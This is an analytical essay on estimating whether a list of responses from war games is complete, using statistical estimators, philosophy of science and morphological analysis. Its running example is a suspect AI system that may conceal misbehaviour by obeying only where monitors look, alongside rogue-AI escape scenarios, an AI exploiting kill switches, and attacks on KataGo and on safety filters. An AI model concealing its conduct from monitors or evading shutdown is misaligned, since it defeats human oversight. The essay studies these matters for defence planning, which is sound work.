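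The set of options also has to stay the same between runs. This is easy to ensure when inspectors all read one document. But RAND made small changes to its AI crisis from one run to the next, and the Intelligence Rising games ran for almost four years, during which AI changed a great deal. A response to a technology that did not exist during the early games may appear only in the last one. The formula would count it as a rare option that players had kept missing, so the estimate would be too high.

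Organisers must also merge duplicates consistently, because Chao's formula squares the number of options seen only once, which magnifies the effect of any inconsistency. The table shows how much a single merging decision can change the estimate in the worked example.

| Decision about duplicates | Distinct options | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the list as it is | 40 | 12 | 6 | 51 |
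| Merge two once-only options into one | 39 | 10 | 7 | 45 |
| Split one twice-seen option into two | 41 | 14 | 5 | 59 |

Two people could merge the entries separately and report both totals. They could also sort the options into a tree, as Gettys's laboratory did, and give an estimate for each level of detail.

### Adversaries who look for the rare option

The hardest assumption to defend is that the future will resemble the runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testing has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will expose one. But an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random from the tester's supply, and one who finds an input that works can use it every time.

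An estimate that one in ten proposals in the next run will be new applies to players similar to those in earlier runs. An adversary with a reason to surprise the government may choose an unlisted option every time. In Go, for example, an estimate based on KataGo's years of self-play and public games would have put the chance of meeting the ring attack close to zero, but a program trained to find weaknesses used it to beat KataGo repeatedly.

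*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. The method relies on the variation in a model's answers. A model that nearly always refuses a request for dangerous instructions may occasionally comply, so each request has some probability of getting a harmful answer even if none appeared in the test.

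They estimate this probability for every test request and keep the ten highest. If *p* is the highest probability expected among *n* requests, −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to these ten and extend it to a larger *n* to forecast the probability for the most dangerous request in a much bigger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

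This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. The method also requires someone to define the harmful behaviour in advance, so analysts could use it to forecast how often an AI system will conceal its activity only if they had already thought of concealment.

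Organisers can make the runs more like an attack by telling several separate red teams to find a winning move, instead of asking players to act like a typical opponent. The options that appear in only one run would then come from people looking for rare moves. A real adversary may still search harder or know more, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

### How much the unseen options matter

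The number of unseen options doesn't indicate how important they are. The 11 in the worked example might all be minor variations on options the analysts already have, or one of them might be concealment, which was enough by itself to reverse the choice between halting and monitoring. How rarely people think of an option is also a poor guide to its value, since few of Gettys's students thought of the best parking action.

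Good options matter most, so an organiser could count only those. Suppose experts judge 15 of the 40 options good enough to consider seriously, and six of these came up once and two came up twice. Chao's formula then gives 15 + (9/10) × 6²/(2 × 2), or about 23. About a third of the good options would be missing, compared with about a fifth of all options. But the estimate is fragile with such small counts. If one of the other good options had come up in two runs instead of three, the estimated total would fall from 23 to 20.

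## What it shows when an exercise finds nothing new

Chao's formula estimates how many options the players have missed, but a government deciding whether to rely on its analysts' list needs to know how likely the list is to be complete. If it holds an exercise and every option the players propose is already on the list, officials should become more confident that the list is complete. They should also become more suspicious that the players were bad at finding options, since that could also explain the result.

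### An argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have analysed a very similar inference. Physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, long before anyone detected it, because they could find no other way to make particle physics consistent. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether a failure to find alternatives can count as evidence for a theory. Their model has four variables:

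- *T*: whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- *Y*: the number of alternatives that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- *F*: whether scientists have looked hard for an alternative and failed to find one.
- *D*: how difficult the search is, given the problem, the scientists' cleverness and their resources.

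The failure bears on the theory only through *Y*. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be the right one. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Someone who already knew how many alternatives exist would learn nothing more about the theory from the failure to find one.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the search.
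3. Having more alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two possible values of *Y*, the smaller one makes both the failure and the theory's adequacy strictly more likely.

It follows that P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*), so failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. A second theorem extends this result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives but are not certain of it.

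The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. In a blog post about the paper, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger say the increase may be tiny. The paper also warns that the failure is evidence for a rival explanation, that the problem is too hard for the scientists working on it. The failure may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

The level of detail matters here too. Dawid and colleagues count theories that differ only in a parameter's value as one theory. Physicists were confident in the general Higgs mechanism but not particularly confident in any specific version of it.

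### A worked example for strategy lists

Dawid and colleagues wrote about scientific theories, so applying their argument to strategy lists is an adaptation. There is some precedent for this. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) uses nearly the same mathematics to show that failing to find a good argument for a claim can be evidence against it.

For a strategy list, *Y* is the number of available options missing from the list at the stated level of detail, and *D* is how weak the players are relative to the problem. The list is complete when *Y* is zero, so testing for completeness does not require *T*.

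Suppose officials assign a probability of 0.3 to the list being complete and 0.5 to the players being weak, and treat the two as independent. If the list is complete, the exercise will find nothing new. If it is incomplete, the probability of finding nothing new is 0.2 with strong players and 0.9 with weak ones.

| Case | Probability before the run | Chance of nothing new | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
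| Complete list, strong players | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 |
| Complete list, weak players | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 |
| Incomplete list, strong players | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.070 |
| Incomplete list, weak players | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.685 |

When the run produces nothing new, the probability that the list is complete rises from 30 to 44 per cent, because the two cases with a complete list account for 0.300 of the 0.685 probability of that result. The probability that the players are weak rises from 50 to 68 per cent, because the two cases with weak players account for 0.465 of it.

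Which of these conclusions gained more depends on the measure, as Dawid and colleagues point out about this kind of comparison. Weakness rose by more percentage points (18 against 14), but completeness rose by a larger proportion of its starting value. Either way, an official who reports only the first increase leaves out half the result.

Officials could interpret the result much better if they knew how good the players were. If they know the players are strong, the probability that the list is complete rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68 per cent. If they know the players are weak, it rises only to 32 per cent, so the exercise was hardly worth holding.

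Repeating the exercise with the same team does not remove the doubt about whether that team is strong. After ten runs with nothing new, the probability that the list is complete would reach 71 per cent. If ten separately recruited teams, each with an independent even chance of being strong, found nothing new instead, it would exceed 99 per cent. The second figure is too high for most real exercises, because teams from the same ministry tend to share weaknesses.

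Players also have to be trying to find new options. Oriti (2017), a physicist working on quantum gravity, argues in *No alternative to proliferation* that scientists should actively develop alternatives to any established theory, however well supported, and not merely tolerate them. Many exercises, including Intelligence Rising, give players little reason to look for new options. If this gives even capable players a 95 per cent chance of proposing nothing new when the list is missing something, a run with nothing new raises the probability that the list is complete from 30 to just 31 per cent.

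### Measuring the players with seeded options

Organisers can measure how well the players find options by withholding some that they already know about, called seeded options, and counting how many the players propose. For example, RAND could leave the shutdown option out of some runs of its AI crisis exercise and see how many groups propose it. If the players never see the strategy list, every option on it can serve as a test, although the obvious ones will reveal little.

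The idea comes from software testing. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that one member of a test team should insert faults into a program for the others to find. If the others find the same share of the real faults as of the inserted ones, the team can estimate how many real faults remain. In a sample problem from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 inserted faults and 219 real ones. On that assumption, they have found about 73 per cent of the real faults, which puts the total at 219/0.73 = 300 and leaves 81 undiscovered.

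This formula fails when an exercise finds nothing new. Zero divided by any success rate is zero, so the estimated number of missing options is zero whether the players found 73 of 100 seeded options or only three. Organisers should instead use the success rate to update their view of how well the players find options.

Suppose the organisers withhold one option from the list, and it is as hard to find as an option that is missing by oversight. Strong players find either kind with probability 0.8, and weak players with probability 0.1. The exercise produces nothing else that is new. If the players found the withheld option, they are probably strong, and the probability that the list is otherwise complete rises to 61 per cent. If they missed it, that probability rises only to 36 per cent. If the organisers withhold five options and the players find four, the players are almost certainly strong,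 and the probability rises to 68 per cent, the same as for players known to be strong.

The players' success with seeded options probably overstates their chance of finding a missing one. Somebody had to think of each seeded option in order to withhold it, but the options still missing have escaped everyone who has worked on the list, so they are probably harder to find. Software testers have the same difficulty, since a fault someone makes up may be easier to find than one that has survived months of testing.

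Organisers can reduce the bias by withholding obscure options, such as those that came up in only one earlier run. In the Oklahoma parking experiments, better public transport would have been a good option to withhold, because so few students thought of it. The players must not have read about the withheld options, so organisers can't use anything in a published plan.

### Independence, circularity and priors

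Critics have questioned several of the assumptions behind the No Alternatives Argument, and their objections do not all carry over to strategy lists.

Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points to the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general theorem without it. The assumption is doubtful for strategy lists too, because a complicated crisis probably offers more options for analysts to overlook and makes them harder to find. In the example, suppose that when the list is incomplete, the chance that players are too weak for the problem is 60 per cent instead of 50. A run with nothing new then raises the probability that the list is complete to 41 per cent instead of 44, so the evidence is slightly weaker but still favours completeness.

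van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, calls the argument circular. Dawid and colleagues try to show that facts about a search can support a theory. But they assume that a theory is more likely to be right when it has fewer rivals, and van Basshuysen sees no reason to accept this without already accepting such facts as evidence. Scientists do not draw theories at random like lottery tickets, so having fewer rivals does not obviously make the theory they hold more likely to be right.

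The paper also gives a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply a background assumption. Ruling out one of the five makes that assumption less likely, and van Basshuysen concludes that the other four should become less likely too. This seems to count the same evidence twice. Ordinary updating raises the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses from a tenth to a ninth, and that result already includes the drop in the assumption's probability to four ninths.

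The charge of circularity is more serious than the counterexample, but it does not affect a test of completeness. A list with no missing options is complete by definition, so officials need no further assumption to get from the number of missing options to completeness. The objection does apply if they want to know whether the list is sufficient, because they must then assume that a list with fewer missing options is less likely to lack an important one. This is plausible, but it could be false if players tend to find the trivial options first. The number missing could then fall a long way without making the list any more likely to be sufficient.

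The most damaging objection in practice concerns the size of the effect. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Menon also rejects Eva and Hartmann's analogy between missing alternatives and missing arguments. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, interprets the objection as saying that the argument matters only if one chooses implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a research field with a record of success.

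If officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that their strategy list is complete, one run with strong players that finds nothing new can raise it to 68 per cent. If they start at 1 per cent, the same run raises it to about 5 per cent. For a list of specific actions, 1 per cent may well be too high, since even the best of the Oklahoma graduate students missed most of the pooled actions. Starting at 30 per cent makes more sense for a list of broad categories.

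Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the prior on experience. If similar theories in the same research programme have often turned out to be right, few alternatives probably existed, and scientists can assume the same for the next theory. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid argue in a later paper, quoted in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), that a failure to find alternatives needs support from at least one other argument, such as this one. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid also stresses that such support is never conclusive.

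To build a record of this kind, a defence ministry could take 20 lists from ten years ago and count how many still seem complete, at their original level of detail, after everything people have since tried or proposed. If six do, 30 per cent is a defensible starting point, though probably a little high, since some omissions will still not have come to light. The best-documented cases are discouraging, because new attackers beat KataGo's patch and a revised version of Anthropic's filters after earlier attackers had failed. But people write more often about searches that missed something than about searches that held up, so these cases may not be typical.

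### Options that nobody has conceived of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even ones that the evidence of the time supported reasonably well. Today's theories may be better, but Stanford doubts that today's scientists are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors. Today's scientists have therefore probably missed serious alternatives too.

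Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber reply that scientific communities may have improved even if individual scientists have not, because the communities are larger and share information better. Stanford answers that the biggest changes in how science works have made it more conservative. Gentleman amateurs could study whatever they liked, but professional scientists depend on colleagues' approval for jobs, publication and grants. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments more highly than made-up studies of unorthodox treatments, though the evidence in both was equally strong. Better communication may not help either, since in models of scientific communities it can lead scientists to agree too early on a mistaken view.

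Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford has not established that science fails to conceive of all the relevant alternatives, or that current theories probably have rivals nobody has thought of. Officials can work out what unconceived options would mean for an exercise without settling this dispute. Suppose they split their 70 per cent probability that the list is incomplete into two parts, with 50 points for cases where some available player might think of at least one missing option and 20 for cases where none of them could think of any. Runs that find nothing new can eliminate the first part but never the second, so the probability that the list is complete cannot rise above 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60 per cent, however many runs the organisers hold.

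Stanford's point about careers applies directly to war games. The players often come from the same institutions as the people who wrote the list, and they depend on those institutions for their next job. An organiser who wants to raise the 60 per cent ceiling has to recruit players who neither come from those institutions nor depend on them for work.

But the problem is less serious for strategies than for scientific theories, because a theory can be true even if nobody has thought of it, whereas an adversary can't deliberately use an option it hasn't thought of. The dangerous options are those that the adversary can think of and the players can't. There may be few of these if the adversary is a human government with similar training, but there could be many more if it is a capable AI system, as the ring attack on KataGo suggests.

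### One new option is enough

If an exercise finds one workable option that is not on the list, the probability that the list is complete falls to zero, whether it was 30 per cent or 99 per cent before. Old Dominion University's *Testing* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's version of this point, that testing can show the presence of errors "but never their absence". Exact search is an exception because it can prove a list sufficient, which the 3/*n* rule cannot do.

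A player's option shows that a list is incomplete only if it is new at the list's stated level of detail. If the list contains "halt", "monitor" and "restrict", a proposal to cut the system's computing power by half is a way of restricting it. The proposal shows that a list of specific actions was incomplete, but not that the three categories were. A proposal to send another AI system against the first probably does show that the categories were incomplete. The option must also be workable, and an umpire may misjudge whether it is.

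Suppose that in 5 per cent of runs that produce nothing new, the judges mistake a variation on a listed option for a new one. A reported find then leaves the probability that the list is complete at about 4 per cent instead of zero, or 13 per cent if the players are known to be weak. The judges can re-examine the option and ask specialists whether it would work. This is easier than confirming that the list is complete, which would require considering every option that nobody has mentioned.

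If an exercise finds a new option, analysts can add it to the list and value it like any other, whether or not it changes the decision. Whether the new list is complete is a separate question.

Finding a new option also raises the probability that the players are strong, in the example from 50 to 89 per cent, exactly as finding one seeded option would. It is arguably better evidence, because the organisers had not thought of the option themselves. If the extended list also starts with a 30 per cent chance of being complete, and the same team's next run adds nothing, that chance rises to 61 per cent. Two runs with nothing new would have raised the original list's chance only to 50 per cent. The discovery may suggest that other options are missing too, in which case the extended list should start lower, but its chance after the next run would still be above 50 per cent if it started above about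 22 per cent.

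## Making a list complete by dividing up the possibilities

Exercises reveal missing options one at a time, and nobody can tell when the last one has been found. An analyst can avoid this problem by dividing the possibilities with yes-or-no questions. Every possibility gets one answer or the other, so none can fall outside the list.

In the example of the suspect AI system, the analysts who overlooked concealment could have asked whether the system obeys where the monitors look and whether it obeys everywhere else. A system that obeys in both places complies, and one that obeys in neither resists. One that obeys only where the monitors look is concealing something, which was the column missing from the table. The fourth combination, a system that misbehaves only where it is watched, sounds pointless, but the analysts would have had to say why. They could have found concealment this way in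 a few minutes, without a war game, although it is much easier to choose the right questions once the answer is known.

### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this method to a much larger question. They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways for each premise to fail:

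- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Logic guarantees the first step, that one premise or the other fails, but not that a stall in AI must come from either science or a ban. Investors could lose interest, or a war could destroy the chip factories. Cappelen and colleagues mention research that stalls for lack of funding, and leave readers to decide which plateau it belongs to. They also describe futures that don't fit neatly under alignment or oversight, such as people merging with AI or several hostile systems holding each other in check. They call their four stories the "main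 paths" to survival and suggest that readers could add an entry for others.

Asking whether humanity survives even if all four stories fail would make the list exhaustive, but a "yes" would be a catch-all category for every other way of surviving.

The gap affects the estimate that Cappelen and colleagues draw from their list. They treat the stories as four layers of safety, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the chances that each layer works when the ones before it have failed, then:

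P(destruction) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄)

If each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is one in 10,000. Adding a fifth layer with a one-in-five chance of working would reduce the 6.25 per cent to 5 per cent, which Cappelen and colleagues give as an example of a significant risk. It would reduce the 66 per cent to about 52 per cent.

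In a commentary on the paper, Dung argues that the method therefore gives only an upper bound on the risk. Dung's main example of a neglected story is a world with many powerful AI systems, some hostile and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such a world as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that a scenario's formal place on the list doesn't matter if nobody thought of it when estimating the probability. Adding a catch-all doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it.

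In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story. They then discuss whether the AI systems would bargain or fight, and whether the friendly ones would be weaker than the hostile ones. This tends to support Dung, because they could not have asked these questions about a catch-all category like "other survival stories".

But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that their overestimate is large. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The true reason could be something else, but it probably won't be. The comparison seems too generous, because people have seen friends miss many parties but have never seen a civilisation live with extremely powerful AI for thousands of years, the period the paper considers. Even experienced mechanics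 greatly underestimated what was missing from a list of reasons why a car won't start.

For the figure to be an upper bound, the estimates for the listed stories must also be right. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the way the layers are related means someone with no view about them should put the risk higher than it first appears.

Dung suggests combining the method with its opposite, which adds up the probabilities of specific ways that AI could destroy humanity. Missing any of these ways makes the total too low, so the total is a lower bound. If the lower bound were 8 per cent and the upper bound from the first method were 22 per cent, the risk would lie between them. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful and doesn't need either list to be complete.

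### Three options chosen by judgement

Most lists of responses come from an expert's judgement of what is worth considering. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against an AI that has escaped control and spread around the world. The United States could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the Internet, or release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

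Vermeer chose these because they might work globally and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. The paper presents them as a sample and doesn't claim the list is comprehensive. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI. Vermeer also briefly considered microwave weapons and strikes on power or computing infrastructure, but dropped them because they would be hard to use globally.

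Vermeer finds serious problems with all three options. For example, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse might take about 150 nuclear detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread globally, so preventing the crisis is extremely important. That may well be right, but Vermeer examined only three options, and a conclusion about existing tools in general needs a list that covers them all. Vermeer calls the conclusions initial and asks for research into other options.

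Vermeer's criteria can also serve as three yes-or-no questions: whether a response is technical, whether it has global reach, and whether one country can carry it out alone at short notice. The answers divide all possible responses into eight categories. Vermeer's three options all fall into the same category, so an analyst who listed all eight would immediately see that the other seven were empty.

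### Good and bad actions in one category

The drawback of broad categories is that they can combine very different actions. Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the Internet:

| Method | Whose cooperation or control it needs | Vermeer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks | Nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Very difficult, and a capable AI might find other routes |
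| Disable the servers at the root of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them based in US territory | Probably more practical, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physically disconnect the places where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Probably infeasible |

An analyst who gives "shut down the Internet" a single value must have one of these methods in mind, or some average of them.

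The same problem can reverse a decision. Restricting the suspect AI system was worth 70 if it complied and 30 if it resisted, for an average of 50 at even odds. Suppose officials announce the restriction a week in advance, and a system that resists uses the week to copy itself elsewhere, an outcome worth −50. The average falls to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × (−50) = 10. Monitoring was worth 45 and halting 40, so "restrict" covers both the best action available and one much worse than either alternative. If the analysts recommend only "restrict", the people who carry it out may choose the worse version.

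More questions would separate these actions, but ten independent yes-or-no questions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 categories, and analysts would have to assign a value to each one.

### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered a systematic way to make finer divisions. According to Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, Zwicky wanted to investigate all the relationships in a problem that has many dimensions and is hard to express in numbers. The analyst chooses several dimensions, lists the possible values of each, and considers every combination. A small grid for responding to a rogue AI might look like this:

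| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| What the government acts on | The AI itself, the computers it runs on, or the network |
| Who takes part | The government alone, with companies, or with other governments |
| How it acts | Secretly or openly |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. One is to work secretly with companies to target the computers the AI runs on, perhaps by having them switch off machines under the pretence of routine maintenance. Few people would think of that if just asked for ideas.

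Some combinations make no sense, and the analyst can remove them by checking the values in pairs. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains that this also tests whether the concepts are clear. Checking pairs saves much work in a large grid, since six dimensions with five values each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

In the small grid, nobody could shut down the network secretly, so the analyst can remove three combinations and keep 15. The analyst should keep the combinations in which a government acts alone against the network, even though no government controls the whole Internet. Removing them would exclude Vermeer's second method, which the United States might manage largely within its own territory. Such a judgement resembles an umpire's ruling, but a mistake can do far more damage, because rejecting one pair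 in the large grid removes 625 combinations.

A grid is complete only for the dimensions and values the analyst chose. This one has no place for companies that act without the government, because the analyst didn't list that value. It also has no dimension for timing, so it doesn't distinguish opening a channel to Beijing before a crisis from trying to open one during it. Bargaining with the AI and deleting it both count as acting on the AI itself. If the analyst thought to add a fourth dimension, force or persuasion, it would separate the two and double the grid to 36 combinations.

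### What players can test

Every move fits into an exhaustive set of categories, so an exercise can't prove the set incomplete. It can still show that the categories are poor. Organisers could have two people sort the players' moves independently. If they often disagree, the categories are unclear. For example, Cappelen and colleagues disagreed with Dung about whether to classify a world of competing AI systems as oversight.

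An exercise can also test a list that was never meant to be exhaustive. Participants in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe wanted five main things, and only one of them, attacking the AI, clearly meets Vermeer's criteria. Vermeer excluded the others on purpose, but the result shows how small a part of the problem those criteria cover.

Organisers should next ask experts to value the moves within each category. A wide range of values is harmless if every move in the category is better than the alternatives, or if every move is worse. If some are better and some worse, as with the two versions of restriction, the analysts should split the category.

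Analysts should also count how many of the players' moves fit only under the catch-all category, "other". If players propose 60 distinct moves and 12 fit only there, the named categories miss a fifth of what players thought of, and analysts should look for something the 12 have in common. Even a single move under "other" could change the decision, so analysts should read every entry, however few there are.

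### Changing the probabilities

When a new possibility appears, the analysts have to give it some of the probability they had assigned elsewhere. Ordinary rules for updating beliefs don't cover this case, because they apply when someone learns that a possibility they had already considered is true.

The economists Karni and Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added, a rule called Reverse Bayesianism. The original example followed this rule by lowering the probabilities of compliance and resistance by the same proportion to make room for concealment, which put the threshold for halting at about 5 per cent.

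Karni and Vierø's rule looks doubtful here. Officials probably thought compliance likely because the system had behaved well, but a system that conceals its activity would have behaved equally well. The probability of concealment, *q*, should therefore be taken mainly from compliance. If all of it is, the value of monitoring is 90 × (0.5 − *q*) − 50*q* = 45 − 140*q*, which falls below 40 when *q* exceeds about 3.6 per cent. Officials who put concealment at 4.5 per cent should then halt, whereas under Karni and Vierø's rule they should monitor.

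*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) examines whether the usual advice to change only the beliefs that new information affects can extend to new possibilities. In a talk on this work at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argued that Karni and Vierø's rule does not hold in general and that the arguments for it are unconvincing. Steele and Stefánsson defend a narrower rule. A sensible restriction would be to keep the old proportions only when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare, which would exclude concealment.

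Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, cites counterexamples to the rule by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He proposes that people first revise the set of possibilities they are aware of, and only then extend their probabilities to it. In the example, officials would first decide whether "complies" had meant genuine compliance or only the appearance of it. If it had meant the appearance, that entry already included concealment, so concealment's probability should come from it. Much of the disagreement about the probabilities may be about this first step.

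Steele and Stefánsson think few general rules govern how people must respond when a new possibility surprises them. But in a later talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson argued that surprisingly strict rules apply to people who expect their awareness to grow, as officials do when they commission a war game. For example, if officials are sure that whatever the game reveals will make monitoring look worse, they should arguably value monitoring less now.

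Revising beliefs in this way can also leave people open to manipulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers an opponent who chooses which possibilities someone becomes aware of. It shows that, in general, no policy can be both the best by the person's present understanding and safe from this kind of exploitation. For example, a contractor who wants the government to halt the system could tell officials only about new ways it might misbehave, all of them real possibilities. Officials can reduce the danger by having a separate team look for possibilities that favour the other choice.

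### Acting before the list is complete

Officials often have to act when they expect they have missed something, so it makes sense to protect their ability to change course. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

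One way to prepare for responses that nobody has listed yet is to hold money, skilled staff and computing power in reserve, since these are useful for many responses. Vermeer thinks an AI built to hunt a rogue one might have the advantage of whole data centres set aside for it, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Another response might need the same data centres. Computers held in reserve could be doing other work, so officials should prefer resources with many possible uses over equipment for a single plan.

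They should also give some weight to whether an action can be undone. Suppose an irreversible action is worth 45 and a reversible one 42. If there is a chance *r* that someone soon finds an option worth 80, and only the reversible action leaves it available, the reversible action is worth 42 + 38*r*, which exceeds 45 once *r* is above about 8 per cent. A high-altitude nuclear explosion does badly by this standard because it could destroy the electronics needed for any later response.

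Reversibility can create its own risks, however. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into self-replicating tools, but warns that a rogue AI might find and use it. Waiting isn't always reversible, since the AI may spread in the meantime.

Finally, officials should decide in advance what would make them reopen the list. If they wait until after the exercise, those committed to monitoring may dismiss an awkward new move as a variation on an old one. For the same reason, someone who did not write the list should decide whether to reopen it. In the example, the triggers could be an estimate of concealment above 3 per cent, just below the lower of the two thresholds, or a new exercise in which more than a tenth of the moves fall under "other". Officials should also set a review date in case neither happens, because new technology can create options that did not exist when they wrote the list.
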